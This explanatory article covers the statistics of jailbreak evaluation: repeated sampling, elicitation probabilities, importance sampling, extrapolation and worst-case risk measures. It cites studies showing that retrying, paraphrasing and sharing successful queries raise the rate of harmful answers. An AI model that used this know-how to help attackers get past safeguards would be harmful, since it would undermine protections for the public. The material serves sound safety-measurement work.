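# Repeated Sampling as an Estimate of the Most Effective Jailbreak at Deployment

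## Jailbreaks, random outputs and the gap between testing and deployment

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Developers look for jailbreaks before they release a model, usually by sending it a set of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. A test like this might use a few thousand queries, while attackers can send millions once the model is public.

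Repeated sampling gets more information from the small test. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so the tester sends each query many times and records the share of harmful answers. A 2025 proposal uses the highest of these shares, measured or forecast for a larger number of queries, to estimate how well the best jailbreak will work after release.

A query is one input sent to the model, and an output is one answer sampled from the model. A harmful request is the goal behind a query, and an attacker can phrase the same request as many different queries.

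### How a model samples an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's model Claude, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the software randomly draws one token according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. A 300-token answer takes 300 draws, and an unusual draw near the start can change everything after it.

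Temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, so a token i with score zᵢ has probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose an answer can open with only two tokens, one leading to a refusal and the other to compliance, and the second has a probability of one in a thousand at temperature T = 1. Doubling T takes the square root of the odds, which raises the chance of compliance to about 3%. Halving T squares the odds, which lowers the chance to about one in a million. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which here leads to a refusal.

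Even then, identical queries do not always produce identical answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the leftover variation to server load. A busy server handles requests in larger batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

Attackers cannot always choose the temperature. Release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) state that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error when a customer sets it to anything but the default, which Real Python gives as 1.0. Customers therefore cannot raise the temperature in the hope of stranger answers. They also cannot set it to 0, so every answer from these models involves chance.

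### Why a model that refuses can still comply

A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, some of it harmful. Its developer then adjusts it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank answers and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that this second stage makes harmful content less likely but does not remove the model's ability to produce it.

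The usual training objective helps to explain why. It rewards preferred answers and subtracts a penalty, called the KL penalty, for moving away from the model's starting distribution. Developers include the penalty to keep the text fluent and to limit gaming of the reward. With a penalty of weight β, the best achievable distribution has a closed form:

p₁(o | x) = p₀(o | x) · exp(r(x, o)/β) / Z(x)

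Here p₀ is the probability of output o for query x before this training, p₁ is the probability after it, r is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. An exponential is never zero, so any answer the starting model could give remains possible. *Mission Impossible* (2024) makes this point about harmful answers, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) sketches a proof that the best policy under the penalty keeps some chance of bad outputs. Such outputs can still become rare. If a refusal and a harmful answer start out equally likely, and the refusal earns a reward higher by 10β, the harmful answer's probability falls to about one in 22,000.

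The claim that failure has a non-zero chance is weak on its own, because softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero. In theory, a model could therefore produce any text, including texts with a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ that nobody will ever see. Some sampling software, however, discards the least likely tokens, which makes certain outputs impossible. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that its own repeated-sampling results do not establish a non-zero failure chance for every possible request. Only measurement can show whether the chances of failure are large enough to matter at realistic volumes.

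*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) sampled 10,000 outputs from each of five safety-trained models for each of 313 harmful queries, with no jailbreak applied. With a single output per query, generated by always choosing the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. Across 10,000 samples per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most robust of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models, and the results may not carry over to the largest ones. Some of the increase may also come from errors by the automatic judge, which had 10,000 chances per query to mislabel a harmless answer, but it would take a lot of mislabelling to explain a rise from 1.6% to 74.0%.

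According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), safety training tends to concentrate its changes on the first few tokens of an answer, and a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. One bad draw can therefore be enough to produce a harmful answer, which makes the example with two opening tokens less artificial than it looks. Filtering outputs reduces the risk further, but Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that the rate of harmful outputs fell with more filtering and then levelled off above zero.

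### Judges and attack success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) defines a jailbreak attack as a change to a harmful prompt, or to the system's settings, that aims to make the system comply. To tell whether an attack worked, a tester needs a judge that labels each output yes or no. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. It substitutes for a standard the tester usually cannot consult directly, such as an expert's ruling on whether the output broke the developer's policy.

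The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. If a tester makes one attempt at each of 100 requests and the judge marks seven outputs as harmful, the ASR is 7%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts requests rather than attacks. A tester who makes fifty attempts at each request, and counts it as a success if any attempt works, will report a higher ASR for the same model. Unless stated otherwise, ASR here means one attempt per request.

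Testing a prompt only once can give the wrong verdict on whether a model refuses it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single output matched the verdict from the full set of samples 92.5% of the time.

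Much of this inconsistency involved requests where the right answer is unclear. In Larsen's closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall flip rate is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for the severe requests that worry developers most.

### Which query, and which output

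Chance determines both which query reaches the model and which output the model gives in response. In statistical terms, the source of the queries, such as a population of users or an attacker model prompted to write them, is the query distribution. Angell and colleagues observe that existing safety tests mostly vary the queries and sample only one or a few outputs for each.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the difference. In model A, every query has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output. In model B, one query in 100 always produces a harmful output and the rest never do. Testing each query once would give an attack success rate of about 1% for both models. But an attacker needs about 100 tries per success against model A, whatever the query, while an attacker who finds one successful query against model B can reuse it or share it. Sending each query 100 times would distinguish the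 two models.

Temperature can change this pattern with little effect on the average success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests through two Llama 2 chat models at a range of sampling settings, with 49 outputs per request at each setting. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. The chance of success fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above it, and some of these then succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

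Studies differ on how many outputs per query are enough. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase in detected jailbreaks came with the move from a small to a moderate number of samples, and concluded that a moderate number is often sufficient. Angell and colleagues report queries that produced harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more samples. These findings are compatible, because twenty samples will probably detect a query that produces harmful output one time in ten but will almost certainly miss one that does so one time in 10,000. Whether a query that fails so rarely deserves attention depends on how often people will send it.

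### From a thousand queries to billions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation set contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model receives billions a day. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, ChatGPT takes about a thirtieth of a second to receive as many messages as there are queries in a 1,000-query test. The volume has probably grown since then, because OpenAI's count of active users passed one billion in 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

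Most of those messages are harmless. The number of attempts at a given kind of harm, which is what matters for jailbreaks, is much smaller and much less certain. If one message in 10,000 were such an attempt, 2.5 billion messages a day would include 250,000 attempts.

Take a failure that occurs with probability one in a million on each query, independently of the others, and send a million queries. The expected number of failures is 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 1. The chance of seeing at least one is

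1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

The average is one failure, with a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote, but they approximate the chance of a failure by the expected number of failures, which gives 1. That approximation works only when the expected number is well below one, as in a test of 1,000 queries, where the chance of seeing this failure is about 0.1%. A developer could run that test 1,000 times with fresh queries and expect a clean result in all but one. Three million queries after release would raise the chance to 95%.

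This is why a developer wants an estimate of the worst case before release, while it can still retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the launch. A test that finds no failures is weak evidence about a failure this rare, and for the most serious harms, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes, a single failure could be catastrophic. Estimates of average behaviour are already fairly good. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used samples of real traffic to predict how often three OpenAI models would misbehave in use, and across 60 comparisons the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But a jailbreak that works nearly every time and that only a handful of people have found would barely affect an average over ordinary traffic.

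Jones and colleagues instead use a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability among all the queries sent at deployment. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one output sampled from it shows the harmful behaviour. They write that the maximum is intuitively "a proxy for the 'most effective jailbreak' at deployment". If the maximum over a million queries were 0.4, the most effective query would produce the harmful behaviour four times in ten. Their misuse experiments draw the test and deployment queries from the same source and assume non-adaptive attackers, who do not change their next query in response to earlier answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

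## How likely one query is to draw out a harmful answer

A forecast of the highest elicitation probability starts from estimates for individual queries. For a query x, the elicitation probability is

p(x) = Pr[J(o) = 1], with o a random output from t(o | x)

Here t(o | x) is the probability that the target, the model under test, answers query x with output o. J(o) is 1 if the judge labels the output harmful and 0 otherwise. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query-risk. It depends on the query, the model, the sampling settings and the judge, so a tester who raises the temperature or loosens the judge's threshold is measuring a different quantity.

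To estimate it, the tester sends the query k times, counts the harmful outputs s, and divides:

p̂(x) = s/k

The fraction of k sampled outputs that are harmful is, on average, equal to p, the probability that the query draws out a harmful answer. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k). For a query that succeeds 30% of the time, 100 outputs give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. For rare behaviour the relative error matters more. It is roughly 1/√(kp), where kp is the expected number of harmful outputs, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 harmful outputs. At a rate of one in 10,000, that requires a million outputs for a single query. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a rate of one in a billion requires about 10¹¹.

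### What a clean result leaves open

Many harmful queries to a safety-trained model produce no harmful output in a test of ordinary size, and the estimate is then exactly zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a zero of this kind cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. It does set an upper limit, though. The chance of k clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)^k, and the 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

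(1 − p)^k = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

If all k = 1,000 outputs are clean, the 95% upper limit on the query's success rate is about 0.3%. A query that succeeds 0.3% of the time would still pass this test about one time in twenty, and a million attempts with it after release would produce about 3,000 successes. Ten thousand clean outputs lower the limit to 0.03%, or 300 successes in a million attempts. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3 million clean outputs for each query.

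The true rate may be far below the 0.3% limit, so 0.3% is not a best guess. But the 5% chance of a miss applies to each query separately. If a test set contains 20 queries, each with a true rate of 0.3%, on average about one of them will produce no harmful outputs in 1,000 samples.

The estimate is also imprecise when only a few outputs are harmful. Ten harmful outputs in 10,000 samples give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

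### Ten thousand outputs per request

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs per query, so they can rule out rates above about 0.03% for any query where they saw no harmful output. Their 313 queries come from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. They sampled at temperature 1 and counted an output as harmful if an automatic judge gave it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful output for each of the five models. "Greedy" means a single output at temperature 0.

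| Model | Greedy, one output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column counts a request that drew a harmful answer once in 10,000 outputs the same as one that did so half the time. Its figures also depend on the number of outputs sampled. A request with a true rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, and one with a rate of one in a million has a 1% chance, so more sampling would raise all but the highest figures further.

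More sampling can change which of two models looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie in the greedy column. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request. The two models must differ in how their elicitation probabilities are spread across requests. Llama-3.1-8B has more requests that draw out a harmful answer only very rarely, and it takes many samples to find them. A developer choosing between the two would need to know how many attempts to expect.

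### Ordinary rewordings

All these figures come from one wording of each request. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without asking it to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309. The researchers then estimated the elicitation probability of every paraphrase with importance sampling, which takes less compute than direct sampling.

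The rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from about one in eight million to 28%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from one in 5,000 to 45%. For another request, the worst paraphrase reached only about 0.15% on Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, although one wording reached 14% on Qwen2.5-7B.

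Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect of paraphrasing, because an estimate can be the highest partly through random error. To measure the effect directly, Angell and colleagues took a subset of 100 requests and, for each one, sampled 100 outputs for the original wording and 100 for the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% to 61% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% on Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B. So the effect is real, but some of it may come from paraphrases that ask for something milder. Among the published examples, one paraphrase drops the mention of an assault and another drops the stated intent to deceive.

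An elicitation probability is a property of one query, so a low value is weak evidence about other wordings of the same harmful request. Suppose that 24 of 25 wordings each produce a harmful answer one time in a million, and the last does so 19% of the time. A tester who picks one wording at random has a 96% chance of picking a safe one, and 10,000 outputs from it would almost certainly all be clean. Users who spread themselves evenly over the 25 wordings would get a harmful answer 0.76% of the time. If the tester instead divided the 10,000 outputs evenly, with 400 for each wording, they would almost certainly find the weak one. They would have a looser limit on the others, since 400 clean outputs only rule out rates above about 0.75%.

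### Importance sampling

Testing all 7,725 paraphrases directly, with 10,000 outputs for each, would take about 77 million outputs per model. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing outputs from a different model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers much more often. The tester then corrects for the difference between the two models.

Wu and Hilton began this line of work on language models, in a simpler setting. They asked how often a random input would make a small model output one particular token. The model always output its most likely token, so only the input was random. They picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion random inputs, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling did better than the main alternative, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations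 and extrapolates into its tail. Angell and colleagues instead hold the query fixed and apply importance sampling to the outputs.

The derivation is short. Write the elicitation probability as a sum over all possible outputs:

p(x) = Σₒ t(o | x) · J(o)

Let q(o | x) be the probability that the proposal gives output o. Multiplying and dividing each term by it changes nothing:

p(x) = Σₒ q(o | x) · [t(o | x) / q(o | x)] · J(o)

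The sum is now an average over outputs from the proposal, with each harmful output weighted by the ratio in brackets. The tester draws k outputs from the proposal and computes

p̂(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ wᵢ · J(oᵢ), where wᵢ = t(oᵢ | x) / q(oᵢ | x)

This estimate is right on average for any proposal that could produce every harmful output the target could produce.

Suppose the target answers a query harmfully with probability 0.0001 and the proposal does so with probability 0.5. If the proposal makes every harmful output 5,000 times more likely, each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 of 1,000 samples from the proposal will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. With 1,000 samples drawn directly from the target, there is about a 90% chance that none will be harmful, and reaching a 3% standard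 error would take about 10 million samples.

Real proposals do much worse than this ideal. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched their estimates from 10,000 outputs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that about 500 samples were enough for rates around one in 10,000. They also used the method on harmless but leading questions to measure how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. The advantage over direct sampling was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

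### Why the saving is 10 to 20 times and not 10,000

The loss comes from uneven weights. A proposal may produce plenty of harmful answers but favour kinds that the target rarely gives. Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. If r is the proposal's rate of harmful outputs, the variance of the estimate relative to p² is

(1/k) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term shrinks as harmful outputs become more common. In the second term, χ² measures how much the proposal's mix of harmful outputs differs from the target's, and it is zero when the two mixes match.

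The second term can be large even with the rates in the example above, 0.0001 and 0.5. In this version, the target's harmful answers come in two equally common kinds, but the proposal gives one kind almost half the time and the other only once in 10,000 outputs. In about 90% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is half the true value. In most of the rest, it appears once, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is more than five times too high. The average is still correct, but the advantage over direct sampling drops from 10,000-fold to fourfold. In the 90% of tests that miss the second kind, every observed weight is the same, so the tester can't tell from the weights that the estimate is too low.

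Long answers make the weights harder to control, because each weight is a product of ratios, one per token. If the target's probability exceeded the proposal's by just 2% at each of 300 tokens, the weight would be about 380. To limit this, Angell and colleagues make the proposal from the target itself, by partly suppressing a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, and blend its token probabilities with the target's. They can also have the proposal write only the first part of an answer and let the target finish it, so that every later ratio is exactly 1. This suits a model whose safety training mainly changed the first few tokens. They choose the settings with a search over a tenth of the requests, then use the same proposal for every request.

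The accuracy of the results for very rare outputs is unknown. Yang and colleagues note that the reference values in this test go no lower than one in 10,000, the smallest non-zero rate that 10,000 outputs can show. The comparison leaves out queries with a reference value of zero. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, and no direct sample of practical size could confirm them. The evidence that paraphrases matter does not depend on these estimates, because the direct check shows the same pattern.

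*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tested the method independently on Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples, its average estimates over five runs were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm with reference rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The paper's own method samples only from the original model, but pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that look more likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others, adjusting the answers' weights to match. Its estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%.

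These errors are large, given that the harmful outputs are not very rare. At a rate of 2.6%, directly sampling 1,024 outputs gives a standard error of only about 19% of the rate. The errors may be large partly because the proposal in this test was about as safe as the target. In the first category, 2.3% of its outputs were harmful, compared with 2.6% for the target. The result shows how much the estimate depends on finding a good proposal, but it is a poor guide to how well a well-tuned one would perform.

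Yang and colleagues estimate much smaller probabilities by training the proposal's weights for each event, with a penalty for moving too far from the target. Using GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, they estimated probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ with 128 samples after training. Typically, 95% of the estimates for an event were within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Each event was the appearance of a chosen token in an output of up to 50 tokens, which made it possible to compute precise reference values. Harmful answers can take many more forms than a single token, and it is harder to write a training signal for them.

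For a safety decision, an estimate that is too low does more damage than one that is too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses Wu and Hilton's setting to compare a new method with an older one that tends to overestimate. The new method usually scored better when the scoring penalized both kinds of error about equally, but the older one could do better when it penalized underestimates much more.

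### Methods that do not need the weights

Importance sampling as Angell and colleagues use it requires the model's weights, both to build the proposal distribution and to compute the ratios. A developer testing its own model has the weights, but an outside auditor who can only send queries usually doesn't.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from statistical physics that works from outputs alone. The method cuts a finished text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours extreme scores. Repeating this many times makes rare outputs more common in the sample. Because the strength of this bias is known, the tester can correct for it and recover the original probabilities. An auditor would still need an interface that lets the model continue a partial answer.

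*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested its method on a tiny model that writes children's stories, measuring how hard the text was to read and the probability the model assigned to it. According to its lay summary, the method used 8 million generations to reach outputs with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Harmfulness is a harder target because the method needs a score that changes gradually, and a yes-or-no judge can't show that one refusal is closer to compliance than another. Yang and colleagues ran the method on their own token events and found that it handled moderately rare ones well but never hit those with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

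*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also needs only ordinary access, and its tests include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it varies the prompts and uses greedy outputs, so it measures how common a behaviour is across an artificial set of prompts rather than the probability that one query elicits it.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

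Importance sampling fails when the proposal never produces the outputs that matter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, gives an extreme case from their setting, a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the function as random. Some methods therefore estimate a rare probability from a pattern, without needing to observe the rare event.

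Pernice and Aranguri (2026) do this in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They use Qwen 3 4B and a variant of it that has lost most of its tendency to refuse, and they blend the scores that the two models give each token:

score(α) = α · original + (1 − α) · variant

At α = 0 the blend is the unsafe variant, and at α = 1 it is the original model. The blend's rate of compliance with a harmful request is measured at several values of α where compliance is common enough to observe. In these measurements, once the rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. Fitting that line and extending it to α = 1 gives an estimate of the original model's compliance rate.

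If the rate were 10% at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line to α = 1 would give a rate of one in 100,000. A few thousand outputs would be enough to fit the line, while direct sampling would take about 100,000 outputs, on average, to produce one success.

Their main reported saving, up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling, is for sorting queries, not estimating their compliance rates. They took requests from a public benchmark that had produced no compliance in 100 outputs, and tested how well each method separated those that produced compliance at least once in 100,000 outputs from those that never did. A method can put queries in the right order and still get every probability wrong by a factor of ten. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampler drew directly from the unsafe variant, without the blending and switching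 that Angell and colleagues use to keep weights even.

The straight line has no theoretical basis, and Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that it may not hold in other settings. More sampling at lower values of α would measure the line more precisely but would not show whether it continues to α = 1. In the example, if the line were half as steep beyond α = 0.8, the true rate would be one in 10,000, ten times the forecast.

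## What "worst case" can mean, and the argument for the proxy

An elicitation probability describes one query, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a measure that covers all the queries people will send. Strictly, the worst case is the highest elicitation probability of any possible input. For most models, that maximum may be close to 1 because of some string of characters that nobody will ever type. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) addresses a similar problem with image classifiers. Training against the worst possible distortion of each image can be overly conservative and make the classifier worse at its ordinary task, so the paper proposes training for robustness to most distortions instead of all.

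Jones and colleagues narrow the worst case differently, by considering only the n queries that a given source would produce. They define three measures of the risk from those queries.

### Three measures

Let x₁, …, xₙ be n queries drawn independently from a query distribution. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them:

W = max p(xᵢ)

Another n draws would give another maximum, so W is partly a matter of luck. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues use a fixed quantity, Q(n), which is the level that a random query reaches with probability 1/n:

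Pr[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n

A 100-year flood is defined in the same way, as the level that a river has a 1% chance of reaching in any given year, and a century may have several such floods or none. The chance that at least one of n queries reaches Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63% when n is large. So even if a developer knew Q(n) exactly, the actual maximum would usually be higher.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ:

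F(τ) = Pr[p(x) > τ]

The quantity that Wu and Hilton estimated is a special case, in which each input either always triggers the behaviour or never does. Angell and colleagues give the formula that connects behaviour frequency to the worst query:

Pr[W > τ] = 1 − (1 − F(τ))ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 works more than half the time, a set of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such query, and a set of 30,000 has a 95% chance.

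Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of the n queries once:

A = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − p(xᵢ))

When all the elicitation probabilities are small, aggregate risk is close to 1 − exp(−Σᵢ p(xᵢ)), so it depends on their sum, while worst-query risk depends only on the largest. Aggregate risk can never be lower than worst-query risk, because the riskiest query alone contributes that much.

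### How the measures disagree

The table gives all three measures for four invented sets of queries, with a threshold of 0.1 for behaviour frequency.

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 queries at 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | above 99.99% |
| 1,000 queries at 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 63% |
| 999 queries at 0.0001, one at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 37% |
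| 980 queries at 0.0001, 20 at 0.3 | 0.3 | 2% | 99.9% |

In the top row, the best query succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, yet at least one harmful answer is almost certain across the 10,000 queries, since 1 − 0.999^10,000 is about 0.99995. In the third row, the best query is 300 times as effective, but the aggregate risk is only about 37% (1 − 0.9999^999 × 0.7), and most of that comes from the one strong query. The smaller number of queries explains only part of the difference. If both sets had 1,000 queries, the set without a strong query would still have the higher aggregate risk, 63% against 37%.

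The third and fourth rows have the same worst-query risk but different behaviour frequencies. An attacker who picks queries at random would need about 1,000 picks to find a strong one in the third row and about 50 in the fourth.

In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability. They use both ideas when explaining their work. In a summary for general readers, they describe a jailbreaking technique that looks useless after thousands of attempts but works after a million, which is an example of aggregate risk. The paper's phrase "most effective jailbreak" refers to worst-query risk.

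### Which measure fits which attacker

Worst-query risk measures how reliable one query is, while aggregate risk measures whether anything gets through. Attackers differ in which of these they need.

An attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs to get only one. For example, someone who asks for a program can run it and try again if it fails. A query with elicitation probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so a query at 0.001 takes about 1,000, which a script can easily make. Aggregate risk and ASR@N, its counterpart for repeated attempts at the same request, are the better measures for this attacker. The most effective attack may also depend on how many attempts the attacker can make. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse with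 a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

Retrying helps much less if the attacker cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Suppose a query produces a correct harmful answer with probability p, a plausible but wrong answer with probability f, and a refusal the rest of the time. The attacker can at least recognise refusals, and retries until something looks like an answer. The chance that it is correct is

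p / (p + f)

and more retries do not change it. With p = 0.001 and f = 0.009, the attacker gets an apparent answer after about 100 attempts, and nine times in ten it is wrong. With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, it takes two or three attempts, and the answer is correct 75% of the time. Since p + f cannot exceed 1, this chance is never lower than p, so a high worst-query risk guarantees that the attacker can put some trust in the best query's answers. A low one guarantees nothing. If the model either refuses or answers correctly, an attacker can sit through 999 refusals and trust the first answer that appears.

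Research on ordinary tasks has found the same limit. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a set of incomplete tests. Some of the passing programs were wrong, and drawing more samples could not lower the share that were. With a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten and could be zero for weak models. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose above 95% as the number of samples grew, but three common methods for picking out the correct answer stopped improving before 100 samples. An attacker without expertise would probably have similar trouble picking out a correct technical answer.

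Other attackers need a long series of correct answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) argues that a language model gives a non-expert substantial help with a complex scientific process only if it reliably answers the vast majority of the questions that come up, in detail. Research on AI agents has separate measures for the two situations. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, introduced in *τ-bench* (2024), is the chance that all k succeed. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a pass^k far below pass@k suggests that success depends heavily on chance.

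If a task has ten independent steps and an attacker gets one attempt at each, a 90% success rate per step gives a 35% chance of completing the task, while a 30% rate gives about six chances in a million. At the 30% rate, an attacker who can check each answer and retry would finish after about 33 attempts in total. The ability to recognise a correct answer therefore matters more in a long task than in a short one.

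Each step is also a different request, and a query that works for one may be useless for the next. These attackers want what Sharma and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five domains of serious harm. The highest elicitation probability for a single request does not measure how well a method works across requests. To forecast the best universal jailbreak, a developer would have to sample methods instead of finished queries, and score each method by the share of requests it gets the model to answer.

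Sharma and colleagues tested for universal jailbreaks with a red team, a group invited to attack the system. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting a model guarded by filters to answer ten harmful questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, they extracted some harmful information, but nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The aggregate risk under that much effort was evidently close to 1, but an attacker who needed all ten answers would have failed. They attacked an early version of the system, which also refused many harmless requests.

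Worst-query risk is the most suitable measure when people share queries that work. If 1,000 people copy a query with an elicitation probability of 0.3, they will get about 300 harmful answers, compared with about one if the probability is 0.001. Sharing also shows which successes were lucky. If 10,000 queries each have a probability of 0.001, about ten will work on the first try, but those ten will fail for nearly everyone else who tries them.

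People do copy successful attacks, at least in a game. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, in which players try to trick a language model into opening one another's virtual bank accounts and can read every attack on their own account. Within a week, players had reused 10.0% of the attacks that broke their defences, compared with 0.03% of matched attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. They rarely reused near-misses, even though the model's reply to these began as if the attack had worked. The game rewarded attacking, so the 10% figure is weak evidence of how often people would share a jailbreak elsewhere. The preference for attacks that had worked seems more likely to carry over. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) builds a similar preference into its simulation of novice users, who choose a prompt from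 a public website with probability proportional to its net votes.

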